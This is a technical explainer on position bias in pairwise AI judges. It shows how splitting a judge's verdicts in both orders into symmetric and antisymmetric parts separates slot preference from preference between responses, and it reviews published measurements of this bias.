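# Splitting an AI judge's pairwise verdicts into symmetric and antisymmetric parts to measure and remove position bias

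## What does a pairwise AI judge do, and how does order affect its verdict?

A pairwise AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, then says which response is better. Developers use these judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for comparing chatbots. One task is to write a travel post about Hawaii, and a short program can't check which of two such posts is more engaging.

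These verdicts are best known for their use in leaderboards. In one of the office-work tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model from a panel of three (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) compares two submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. The company then converts many such results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

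Developers also use verdicts to train models. In Constitutional AI, an early example described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model writes two candidate responses, an AI evaluator selects one, and the selections become training labels. Developers often use such labels to train a reward model, a second model whose scores for single responses guide the training of the first. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. On summarisation, human raters had no clear preference between the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels. Some developers skip the reward model and derive the reward directly from the comparisons. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a trained judge scores every pair within a group of the model's own answers.

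### What the judge returns

The simplest verdict is a choice between A and B. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used this format in some tests and added a third option, C, for a tie in others. The MT-bench prompt also allows ties, and it asks for a short explanation before the letter so that a program can find the verdict at the end of the text.

A graded verdict also shows how strongly the judge prefers one response. The judge in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper behind the Arena-Hard leaderboard, uses a five-point scale from strongly favoring one model to strongly favoring the other. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, codes the five labels from −2 to 2, which makes each verdict a signed margin. Scoring each response separately and subtracting one score from the other also gives a margin. The default prompt in *JudgeArena* (2026)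 requests such scores, from 0 to 10.

The finest-grained verdict comes from the probabilities behind the judge's text, not from the text itself. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. Lee and colleagues ended their prompt where the verdict should come and read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two to add up to one gives a preference of 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second.

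The format of the verdict determines how much of an order effect is visible. A bare choice shows an effect only if the winner changes when the responses swap places. If the judge gives a probability instead, it might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 for the same response after the swap. A record of winners alone would not show this shift, because that response wins both times.

### One pair in two orders

Zheng and colleagues give a real example in which GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, each answered a question about business etiquette norms in Japan. Both answers are tidy lists that cover business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. One also covers dress code and a few phrases of Japanese, while the other includes forms of address and advice to avoid direct eye contact.

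GPT-4 judged the same pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. When the answer with the dress code came first, GPT-4 chose it as more detailed and broader in range. When the answer with the forms of address came first, GPT-4 chose that one for the same reasons. Each explanation cites real features of the answer it favours, so someone who read only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

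A *slot* is a response's position, first or second, in the judge's prompt. An *order flip* is a pair on which the judge picks a different response after the two swap slots, as GPT-4 did here. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour one slot regardless of which response is in it. For example, a judge that always picked the first slot would flip on every pair. Because a bias is a pattern over many pairs, the Japan case alone does not establish that GPT-4 has one.

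In the usual prompt, the label "Assistant A" refers to a position in the prompt, so a judge that first answers A must answer B after the responses trade places to choose the same response again. If it gives the same letter both times, it has chosen a different response each time.

### Log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract because they can't go below 0 or above 1, so much of the work on pairwise judging uses log-odds instead. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm, and are zero when p is 0.5. If a judge gives the first response a 0.8 probability of being better, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are about 1.39. The log-odds for the second response in the same verdict are about −1.39, which differs only in sign.

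The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such comparisons to scores. It gives every response (or every chatbot, or every chess player) a single number r and supposes that

log-odds(x beats y) = r(x) − r(y).

With scores of 3 and 2, the difference is 1, so the stronger side wins with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. The Arena-Hard team does this to rank chatbots, and developers of reward models do it too. *IRPM* (2026) describes how these developers adjust the scoring model until its score differences best predict which response in each pair the labeller chose.

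The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for slots. Swapping x and y only changes the sign of the right-hand side, so the model assumes that presentation order doesn't matter. Statisticians knew long before language models that order sometimes matters in real comparisons, and *DIAL* (2026) traces extensions of the model for order effects back to 1977. A judge with a strong slot preference violates the plain model's assumption. How much this distorts a leaderboard fitted with that model depends on how chatbots are assigned to slots. If one chatbot always appears in the favoured slot, its score includes the judge's slot preference as if it were quality.

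### The discovery in 2023

Two groups documented position bias in May and June 2023, soon after researchers began using GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had each model score pairs of answers to 80 questions, once in each order, on a scale of 1 to 10. They instructed the models not to let the order affect their judgment.

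| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Questions where the result changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

In the third row, with ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna lost almost every question from the first slot and won 66 of 80 from the second, so whoever arranged the prompt could pick the winner. In the second row, where Vicuna faced Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model, GPT-4's verdicts hardly changed when the order was swapped. Wang and colleagues also grouped the questions by the gap between the two answers' scores, and found that GPT-4's conflicting verdicts were concentrated where the gap was a point or less. A modest preference for one slot can decide a close contest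 without changing the result of a lopsided one.

Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of answers that were close in quality. They produced each pair by calling GPT-3.5 twice on an opening question from MT-bench, then had each judge compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same result in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first. The test was hard by design, and even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart, so these figures overstate how often order would decide a comparison between unequal chatbots.

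The same study tested whether the slot itself was responsible by renaming the assistants in the prompt. The share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first slot fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and the share on which it favoured the second rose from zero to 28.7%. Much of the apparent preference for the first slot was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Swapping the answers cannot separate the two preferences, because the name stays with the slot.

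The two papers differ on the direction of the bias. ChatGPT leaned towards the second slot in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, while GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, leaned towards the first in those of Zheng and colleagues. One prompt asked for marks before the explanation and the other for the explanation before the verdict, and the answers being compared also differed. The direction of the bias is therefore probably not a fixed trait that one could look up for each model and subtract. Later judges also show the bias, but to very different degrees. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers changed between 25% and 76% of verdicts, depending on which of three models was judging. The judges in *BayesJudge* (2026) leaned mostly towards the second slot.

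### Two habits that followed

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies, and both became routine. The cautious one is to judge every pair in both orders and award a win only to a response that wins both times. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie. The Japan pair would be a tie under this rule. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that swapping the order is widely used, including to produce training labels.

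The tie rule affects the most quoted result of the MT-bench paper, that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Those figures exclude ties, and because an inconsistent verdict counts as a tie, the 85% covers only pairs on which GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, agreement between GPT-4 and the experts on first-turn questions was 66%, still above the 63% among the experts.

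When the judge returns more than a letter, many developers use *swap averaging* instead of declaring a tie. They have the judge compare the pair in both orders and take the mean preference for each response. Wang and colleagues averaged marks, and Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the two verdict tokens. *Before the Action* (2026) converts a five-level verdict into a share of a win, from 1 down to 0, and averages the two shares. Averaging can produce a winner where the tie rule does not. Suppose a judge strongly favours x when x comes first (+2 for x) and slightly favours y when y comes first (−1 for x). The tie rule gives a tie because the choices disagree, but the mean is +0.5, which Yorke's scoring counts as a win for x.

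Some weak early evidence suggests that judging a pair in both orders is more accurate than repeating one order. Wang and colleagues compared six judgments in one order with three in each order, at the same cost, and checked both against human labels. Using both orders raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. On 80 questions, those gains amount to one or two answers, too few to settle whether using both orders improves accuracy.

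The other method is to judge each pair once, with the responses in random order. Zheng and colleagues called this the more aggressive approach and thought it could work at a large scale. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with 805 instructions, randomized the order from the start, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Google Cloud's product documentation page *Configure a judge model* describes a similar method called "response flipping", which swaps the two responses in half of the calls to the judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order whenever the judge supplies a reward for training. Random order needs only one run per pair instead of two, but it balances the positions only over many pairs. Position can still affect each verdict, which matters little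 for ranking two chatbots but a good deal when the verdict is a training label for one pair.

If a judge picks the first slot every time, as in the extreme case above, the tie rule turns all its pairs into ties. Swap averaging gives each response exactly half a win, and under random order each chatbot wins about half its contests. No chatbot gains from its slot, so the leaderboard looks even-handed, although the judge has compared nothing. These methods remove the position bias from the reported results, but the judge will still pick the first slot in the next pair it sees.

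## What do the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a verdict mean?

A single verdict on a pair combines the judge's assessment of the two responses with any bias it has toward one position. A second verdict on the same pair, in the other order, is enough to separate the assessment from the bias, using only a sum and a difference of the two verdicts.

Let f(x, y) be the *first-slot margin*, which measures how strongly the judge favours the response in the first slot when x is first and y is second. It is negative when the judge favours the second slot. Any of the graded verdicts described earlier can serve as the margin, and so can the log-odds of the two verdict tokens. After the responses trade places, the judge gives a second margin, f(y, x), which is positive if it favours y. Now define

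a(x, y) = (f(x, y) − f(y, x)) / 2

s(x, y) = (f(x, y) + f(y, x)) / 2.

The *antisymmetric part*, a(x, y), is the preference for x over y that follows the responses when they switch slots. Exchanging x and y reverses its sign, so a(y, x) = −a(x, y). The *symmetric part*, s(x, y), is the preference for the first slot on this pair, and exchanging x and y leaves it unchanged. Adding the formulas for a and s gives f(x, y) = a(x, y) + s(x, y), and subtracting a from s gives f(y, x) = s(x, y) − a(x, y).

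The judge from the earlier example strongly favours x when x comes first and slightly favours y when y comes first. Its margins are f(x, y) = 2 and f(y, x) = 1, so a is 0.5 and s is 1.5. The judge mildly prefers x, but its preference for the first slot is three times as large. The two preferences add up to 2 when x comes first and partly cancel when y comes first, leaving 1.

This split is unique. Suppose f = a′ + s′, where a′ changes sign under a swap and s′ stays the same. Then f(x, y) = a′(x, y) + s′(x, y) and f(y, x) = −a′(x, y) + s′(x, y). Half the difference of these margins is a′ and half their sum is s′, so by the definitions of a and s, a′ = a and s′ = s.

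The split works for any judge because any numerical function of two responses is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, just as any function of a real number is the sum of an even part and an odd part. The split only rewrites the judge's verdicts in the two orders as two other numbers, so it can't fit a judge badly, as a statistical model can, and it doesn't explain why the judge prefers a response or a slot.

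A judge whose verdicts don't depend on the order of the responses has s = 0 on every pair, so f(y, x) = −f(x, y). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* counts a pair as inconsistent if this equation doesn't hold. For graded verdicts, this test is stricter than counting the pairs where swapping the order changes the winner, because it also detects shifts that leave the winner unchanged.

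Statisticians have used the same calculation on human tasters. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that Scheffé published an analysis of paired comparisons in 1952 that allowed for order effects. *Developing Multiple Paired Comparisons Model for Analysis of Variance Technique* (Jameel, 2025) applied a version of Scheffé's analysis to six types of potato chips. Fifteen people tasted each pair in one order and another fifteen in the other, and they scored their preference from −3 to 3. For types A and B, the mean score in favour of the first type served was −0.2 when A came first and 1.2 when B did. Half the difference is −0.7, a preference for B, and half the sum is 0.5, a lean towards the type served first.

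### The sign trap

The average preference for x over both orders is a = (f(x, y) − f(y, x)) / 2. The second margin is subtracted because f(y, x) measures a preference for y. This average is easy to confuse with the plain average of the two margins, which is s and no longer contains the preference between the responses.

With probabilities, it is harder to notice when the two verdicts have been averaged without first converting them to preferences for the same response, because the conversion does not involve flipping a sign. Suppose the judge gives the first response a 0.8 chance of being better when x is first, and a 0.6 chance when y is first. The second verdict gives x a chance of 0.4, so the average preference for x is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. Averaging 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.7, which is the average preference for the first slot. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) gives the correct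 formula as [p(x, y) + (1 − p(y, x))] / 2, where p is the probability that the first response wins.

The mistaken average can look plausible. It would give a judge that always picks the first slot a score of 1 on every pair, which suggests certainty, and a judge with firm preferences and no slot bias a score of 0.5 on every pair, which suggests indecision.

This error is easy to make in code that stores only the winning letter. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) translates each letter into the response it stands for before comparing the two orders. The printed formula for the order effect in Jameel's paper has a related error. It adds the average preference for one type over another to the average preference in the opposite direction. The two always cancel, so the formula gives zero for every pair. The error doesn't affect Jameel's figure for the contribution of order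 to the total variation, which Jameel found by subtraction.

### Three responses in a table

With several responses to the same prompt, the margins form a square table. In the table below, each row is the response in the first slot and each column is the response in the second. The numbers are invented.

| Margin f | x second | y second | z second |
|---|---|---|---|
| x first | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| y first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
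| z first | −3 | −3 | 0 |

We split the table by pairing each cell with its mirror image across the diagonal. The cells for x and y hold 3 and 1, so a(x, y) = 1 and s(x, y) = 2. The cells for x and z hold 5 and −3, so a(x, z) = 4 and s(x, z) = 1. The cells for y and z hold 1 and −3, so a(y, z) = 2 and s(y, z) = −1.

| Antisymmetric part a | x second | y second | z second |
|---|---|---|---|
| x first | 0 | 1 | 4 |
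| y first | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| z first | −4 | −2 | 0 |

| Symmetric part s | x second | y second | z second |
|---|---|---|---|
| x first | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| y first | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| z first | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The middle row of the first table shows why one order isn't enough to tell how close a contest is. With y in the first slot, the judge gives y a margin of 1 against x, y itself and z, even though its preferences differ across the three pairs. It prefers x to y, but a first-slot preference of 2 outweighs this. It prefers y to z by 2, but on that pair it leans towards the second slot, which reduces the margin to 1.

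The diagonal holds the *self-comparisons*, in which both slots contain the same response. Here a(x, x) must equal its own negative, so it is zero and the whole margin is symmetric. A judge that prefers one of two identical texts can only be reacting to the slots (or to their labels), so self-comparisons isolate s without swapping the responses. But they don't determine s for other pairs. In the example, s is 1 when x is compared with itself and 2 when x is compared with y.

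The two parts are also *orthogonal*, which here means that multiplying them cell by cell and adding up the products gives zero. The cell for (x, y) contributes a(x, y) · s(x, y), and its mirror image contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. Because f² = a² + s² + 2as in each cell, the last term disappears from the total, leaving

sum of f² = sum of a² + sum of s².

In the example, the squared margins add up to 56, of which 42 come from the antisymmetric part and 14 from the symmetric part, so the slots account for a quarter of the total. *Local asymmetry in spatial interactions* (2025) uses the same cancellation to divide a spatial model's misfit into symmetric and asymmetric components.

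In Jameel's taste test, the squared mean margins, weighted by the number of tasters, add up to 205.94. The preference between chips accounts for 195.28 and order for 10.66, or about 5%. Jameel found no significant effect of order, so that 5% may be due to chance.

The sums add up only if they include both orders of every pair. In the example, the squared margins of the three cells above the diagonal total 35, while the squares of their two parts total 21 and 6. The remaining 8 comes from the product term, which the cells below the diagonal would cancel.

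### When does the choice flip?

The judge chooses the first slot when its margin is positive and the second when it is negative. An order flip means that it chooses the same slot both times, so f(x, y) and f(y, x) have the same sign and their product is positive. That product is

f(x, y) · f(y, x) = (s + a)(s − a) = s² − a².

The choice therefore flips exactly when |s| > |a|, that is, when the judge's preference for a slot is stronger than its preference between the responses. In that case, the judge picks the first slot in both orders if s is positive and the second if s is negative. When |a| is larger, the same response wins in both orders. If |s| and |a| are equal, one of the margins is zero and the judge has a tie in that order.

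In the example, only the pair x and y flips, because its slot preference of 2 is larger than a(x, y), which is 1. If x were a better response and a(x, y) rose to 3, that pair would stop flipping. The judge's flip rate would then fall from one in three to zero, even though its slot preferences hadn't changed. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's conflicting verdicts were concentrated among answers with similar scores.

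A flip rate depends on both how strong the bias is and how close the two answers in each pair are. Shaik and colleagues used the same prompt to measure flips for four small open judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark for testing judges, and on a set of pairs from MT-bench.

| Judge | Flips on JudgeBench | Flips on MT-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
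| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

Every judge flipped less often on the MT-bench pairs, and for two of them the rate fell by more than half. Whether Qwen3-8B looks worse than Qwen3-4B also depends on the set. These differences could come from larger preferences between the MT-bench responses, smaller slot preferences on those pairs, or both, and the flip rate can't separate these explanations. Shaik and colleagues point out that it also can't distinguish a general preference for one slot from position effects that are specific to certain pairs.

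A pair is close here if the judge sees little difference between the two answers. A judge that can hardly tell good answers from bad ones has a small |a| even on pairs an expert would find easy, so a slight slot preference is enough to flip many of its choices. A more discerning judge with the same slot preference would flip less often. A lower flip rate in a newer model therefore doesn't show that its slot preference has shrunk.

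The overall scale of a judge's margins doesn't affect which pairs flip, because doubling every margin would double both the symmetric and antisymmetric parts.

### Verdicts with only two values

Many judges return only a letter. If we code a choice of the first slot as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, a pair judged in both orders has four possible results.

| f(x, y) | f(y, x) | a(x, y) | s(x, y) | Result |
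|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | x wins twice |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | y wins twice |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | flip, first slot both times |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | flip, second slot both times |

Exactly one part is non-zero in each row. Swap averaging keeps a, so it gives a full win to a response that wins in both orders and zero to any pair that flips. This is the same as calling every flip a tie, unless verdicts can take more than two values. For example, if the judge can declare ties and x wins in one order and ties in the other, swap averaging gives x a preference of one half.

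A judge with a zero in the last two rows may still prefer one answer. For example, it might have an underlying preference of 0.5 for x and 1.5 for a slot, but its letter verdicts would show only that the winner changed when the order was swapped. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) describe this loss in a panel of four open model families. They had each family judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts, so a pair with two different winners scored 0.5. The two orders disagreed on 55.4% of pairs, and on 78.8% when Gemma was the judge. They note that averaging cancels pure position-following on these pairs but also discards any real preference.

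When verdicts are two-valued, the square of s is 1 on a flip and 0 otherwise, so the flip rate also equals the symmetric share of the squared margins. The mean of s, the *average slot bias*, is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders minus the share on which it picks the second slot in both orders.

This lets us infer the direction of the flips from two published totals. Awuni and colleagues report that the panel chose the first slot in 77.8% of verdicts. Ignoring the few ties, the average slot bias is 0.778 − 0.222, or about 0.56. This nearly equals the flip rate, so nearly all the flips must have gone to the first slot.

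### A preference between responses need not be about quality

The antisymmetric part, a, contains the effects of everything about a response that stays the same when it changes slots. This includes length, formatting and tone as well as correctness. If a judge favors long answers, it favors them in either slot, so swapping the order doesn't remove that preference from a.

Awuni and colleagues found an influence of this kind after averaging both orders. For each model family, a judge from that family supported its answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The comparison held the answers fixed and changed only the judge, so a difference in quality between families can't explain the result.

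*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues more generally that in comparison data alone, the quality of a response is perfectly confounded with the judge's preference for its presentation. Separating them requires either other data or an additional assumption, which may be wrong. Among the study's fifteen judges, cheap ones had a strong preference for longer answers and frontier ones had none. Two judges could therefore have equally small symmetric parts but differ greatly in how well their preferences track quality.

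The antisymmetric part a doesn't have to be a difference of scores, although the Bradley-Terry model requires it to be. In the example, the judge prefers x to y by 1 and y to z by 2. If these were differences of scores, it would prefer x to z by 3, but the table has 4. The preferences could also run in a circle, with x over y, y over z and z over x. Bradley counts t(t − 1)/2 separate preferences in a general table of t items, but only t − 1 free parameters in a score model. For ten responses, that is 45 preferences against 9 parameters.

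How much this matters depends on the data. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, scores usually fitted well. When they didn't, often one item had a characteristic the others lacked, which affected only the comparisons that included it. Jameel's chips followed a single ranking less closely. Six scores accounted for only 73.91 of the 195.28 that came from preferences between chips, but Jameel judged the remainder statistically insignificant.

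### Slot preference can vary from pair to pair

Many models of order effects add a single constant to a difference of scores:

f(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + b.

Under this model, a(x, y) is r(x) − r(y) and s(x, y) is b for every pair. *DIAL* uses this form in log-odds, with a separate b for each judge. *Estimating Temporal Trends in Preferences Measured by Graded Paired Comparisons* (Huber and Holbrook, 1982) applies it to people comparing saxophone recordings, with an extra term for tastes that changed over the session. The listeners tended to favor the recording they heard second, by 0.16 to 0.40 points on a six-point scale, depending on the group. Order bias explained only 2–4% of the variation in the answers.

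Treating s as the same on every pair is an assumption about the judge, and the split doesn't require it. The assumption can be checked, because if it were true, all flips would favor the same slot, since the sign of s determines which slot wins.

On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge*, Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one, as expected from a constant lean towards the second slot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the second slot in both orders on 68 pairs and the first on 38. Its estimated average bias was close to zero, but the slot still decided the verdict on some pairs, sometimes favouring the first and sometimes the second. Random variation between runs could account for part of that mixture. An average slot bias near zero is therefore weak evidence that order doesn't affect a judge's verdicts.

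### Both parts depend on how the margin is measured

Coding five labels as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 treats the step from a tie to a slight preference as equal to the step from a slight preference to a strong one. The judge's labels give only an order, so the equal spacing is the researcher's choice.

Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, estimated the spacing from data instead. Thirty secretaries had compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-level scale. With a strong preference fixed at 3, his estimates were 2.32 for a moderate preference and 1.93 for a mild one, so most of the distance was between no preference and a mild one. But the uneven scale fitted the data no better than equal steps did, so we can't tell from this experiment which is right.

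For a single pair, the spacing between labels doesn't affect the signs of a and s or whether the pair flips, as long as stronger labels get larger numbers and the scale is symmetric around zero. But spacing can change which chatbot leads in totals over several pairs. Suppose a judge strongly prefers one chatbot's answer on one prompt and mildly prefers its rival's on two others, in both orders each time. The first chatbot leads by 3 − 2 = 1 with equal steps, but trails by 0.86 with Agresti's estimated scores.

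A bounded scale causes a different distortion. The larger of a pair's two margins, ignoring signs, always equals |a| + |s|, so on a scale from −2 to 2 this sum can't exceed 2. The stronger the measured preference, the smaller the slot preference that can be measured. If a judge's underlying preference for x were 2 and its slot preference 1, its margins would be 3 and −1. The scale stops at 2, so the judge would return 2 and −1, and the split would give a preference of 1.5 and a slot preference of 0.5. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) apply the split to five-level verdicts in *The Format is the Filter* and warn of this distortion near the endpoints.

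Taking logarithms also changes the parts. *Quasi-symmetry and geometric marginal homogeneity* (2025) describes a split of square tables of counts or probabilities in which the symmetric part comes from the geometric mean of each pair of mirrored cells. For cells of 9 and 4, the geometric mean is 6, while the ordinary mean is 6.5. Similarly, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a judge's verdicts depend on whether the verdicts are expressed as probabilities or log-odds.

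Even the method of reading the verdict affects the flip rate. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared two methods on 924 pairs for which the judge did not commit to a verdict at the start of its reply. The verdict flipped on 89.7% of these pairs when it was taken to be the verdict letter with the higher probability as the first token, and on 47.5% when it was read after the judge had written its reply.

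## How is position bias measured from swapped verdicts, and how large is it in recent judges?

Judging a pair in both orders gives one value of s, the judge's preference for the first slot on that pair. Researchers describe a judge by summarising hundreds or thousands of these values, and a single summary can be misleading.

Suppose judges P and Q each compare 100 pairs of responses in both orders and return only a letter. Judge P picks the first slot both times on 30 pairs. Judge Q picks the first slot both times on 15 pairs and the second slot both times on 15 others. On the remaining 70 pairs, each judge picks the same response in both orders, so both have a flip rate of 30%. If the first slot is coded as +1 and the second as −1, P's average slot bias is 0.30, while Q's is 0 because its preferences for opposite slots cancel.

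Which number matters depends on how the verdicts are used. On a leaderboard that always shows one chatbot first, P would give that chatbot an unfair lead, but Q would not. If the verdicts are used as training labels for single pairs, the two judges are equally unreliable, even though the average would make Q look reliable.

The *root-mean-square* of s measures the size of the slot preference without letting opposite directions cancel. It is the square root of the mean of s², which is √0.30, or about 0.55, for both P and Q. For verdicts with only two values, this repeats the information in the flip rate. For graded verdicts or log-odds it adds something, because it also counts slot preferences that are too weak to change the winner. It is linked to the average by an identity:

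mean of s² = (average slot bias)² + variance of s across pairs.

A root-mean-square much larger than the average therefore means that the measured slot preference varies a lot from pair to pair.

Shi and colleagues applied three other measures to 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. Repetition stability measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when it is shown the same prompt again. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders. Preference fairness compares how often the judge favours each slot on the inconsistent pairs. It runs from −1 (always the first) to 1 (always the second), so its sign is the opposite of the average slot bias. P and Q both have a position consistency of 70%, but only Q has a preference fairness of 0.

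| Measure | What it summarises | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average slot bias | Mean of s | Preferences for opposite slots cancel |
| Root-mean-square of s | Typical size of s | Direction; noise makes it too large |
| Flip rate | Pairs on which the winner changes | Direction, and shifts that leave the winner unchanged |
| Repetition stability | Agreement between runs of the same prompt | Any effect of order |
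| Position consistency | Pairs with the same verdict in both orders | Direction and strength |
| Preference fairness | Which slot the inconsistent pairs favour | Opposite directions cancel |

The flip rate and position consistency also depend on how close the responses are, since a choice flips only when |s| exceeds |a|.

### How does noise inflate the measured bias?

A judge that samples its words at random can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose each run adds an independent error with mean zero and variance v to the judge's typical margin for that prompt. With one run in each order and errors e₁ and e₂,

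estimated s = s + (e₁ + e₂) / 2

estimated a = a + (e₁ − e₂) / 2.

The two verdicts' errors have a combined variance of 2v. Halving their sum or difference divides that variance by four, so each estimated part has noise variance v/2. This noise averages out when the estimated slot bias is averaged over many pairs, but it inflates the average of the squared estimates, because squared errors are never negative. For a pair with true slot bias s, the expected value of the squared estimate is s² + v/2.

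Noise in the verdicts can make an unbiased judge look biased. If v is 1 for verdicts scored from −2 to 2, a judge with no slot preference on any pair would have a measured root-mean-square bias of about 0.71. Judging more pairs would not reduce this figure, because each new pair brings its own noise.

Repeated runs fix the problem. If a researcher runs each order k times and averages the margins, the noise variance of each part falls to v/(2k). The researcher can then estimate v from the spread between runs of the same prompt and subtract v/(2k) from the mean of the squared estimates to remove the excess. Alternatively, the researcher can estimate s twice from separate runs and multiply the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the expected value of the product is s². Both methods need at least two runs per order.

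When verdicts have only two values, v/2 is the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree. The corrected mean of s² is therefore the flip rate minus this rerun disagreement rate, averaged over the two orders. A judge that picked at random would flip on half of all pairs and change its verdict on half of all reruns, so its corrected mean would be zero. A judge that flips on 30% of pairs and changes 8% of its verdicts on a rerun has a corrected mean of 0.22.

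A figure of 8% is realistic. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1, where a model samples tokens according to their probabilities. At temperature 0, the model always takes the likeliest token, so reruns mostly agree and there is little noise to subtract. But reruns can agree even when the model is uncertain. When the same researchers read a judge's probabilities directly, 43% of pairs had a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

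### A measurement on five-level verdicts

Gondara and colleagues estimated the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the verdicts of three judges that were choosing training data for another model. The candidates were 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. A judge compared each candidate with an *anchor*, a fixed response to the same prompt that GPT-4 had rated slightly above the middle. The judge could call either response much better or slightly better, or declare a tie, and the researchers coded these verdicts from +2 to −2. For 500 candidates per judge, they ran the comparison in both orders, always taking the most likely token.

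| Judge | Mean preference for the candidate | Average slot bias | 95% interval for slot bias | Ties when both responses are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | −0.42 to −0.24 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | −0.42 to −0.24 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | +0.79 to +0.99 | 42.3% |

DeepSeek and Qwen leaned towards the second slot, while Nemotron leaned strongly towards the first on the same inputs. The negative preferences for the candidates are expected because the anchors had above-average ratings. To test whether these preferences tracked quality, Gondara and colleagues correlated each pair's antisymmetric part with the gap between the two responses' GPT-4 scores. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and only 0.10 for Nemotron.

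The averages understate how much the slot affected DeepSeek's and Qwen's verdicts. The paper doesn't report a root-mean-square, but its intervals allow a rough estimate. With 500 pairs, an interval of ±0.09 around the mean implies that s had a standard deviation of about 1.0 across pairs. With an average of −0.33, the root-mean-square is about 1.1, more than three times the size of the average. The same calculation gives about 1.4 for Nemotron. When it is applied to both parts, the slots account for roughly a third of DeepSeek's squared margins, half of Qwen's and three quarters of Nemotron's. The judges always took the most likely token, so noise between runs can explain little of this variation, and their slot preferences must have differed a good deal between pairs.

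Comparisons between identical responses support that conclusion. The anchor was itself one of the candidates, so each judge also compared 4,000 responses with exact copies. Nemotron's mean verdict on these pairs was +0.92, almost the same as its slot bias on different responses. Gondara and colleagues take these comparisons as confirming the bias, which is right for Nemotron but not for DeepSeek or Qwen. DeepSeek declared a tie on 95.8% of identical pairs, so even if every other verdict had strongly favoured the second slot, its mean would be only −0.08, far from the −0.33 it showed on different responses. Qwen's mean could not have been beyond −0.01.

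A constant slot preference doesn't explain those two judges' results. They may have returned ties in the self-comparison test because the two texts were identical. A judge can pass that test almost perfectly and still favour one slot when the responses differ.

### From slot bias to selection

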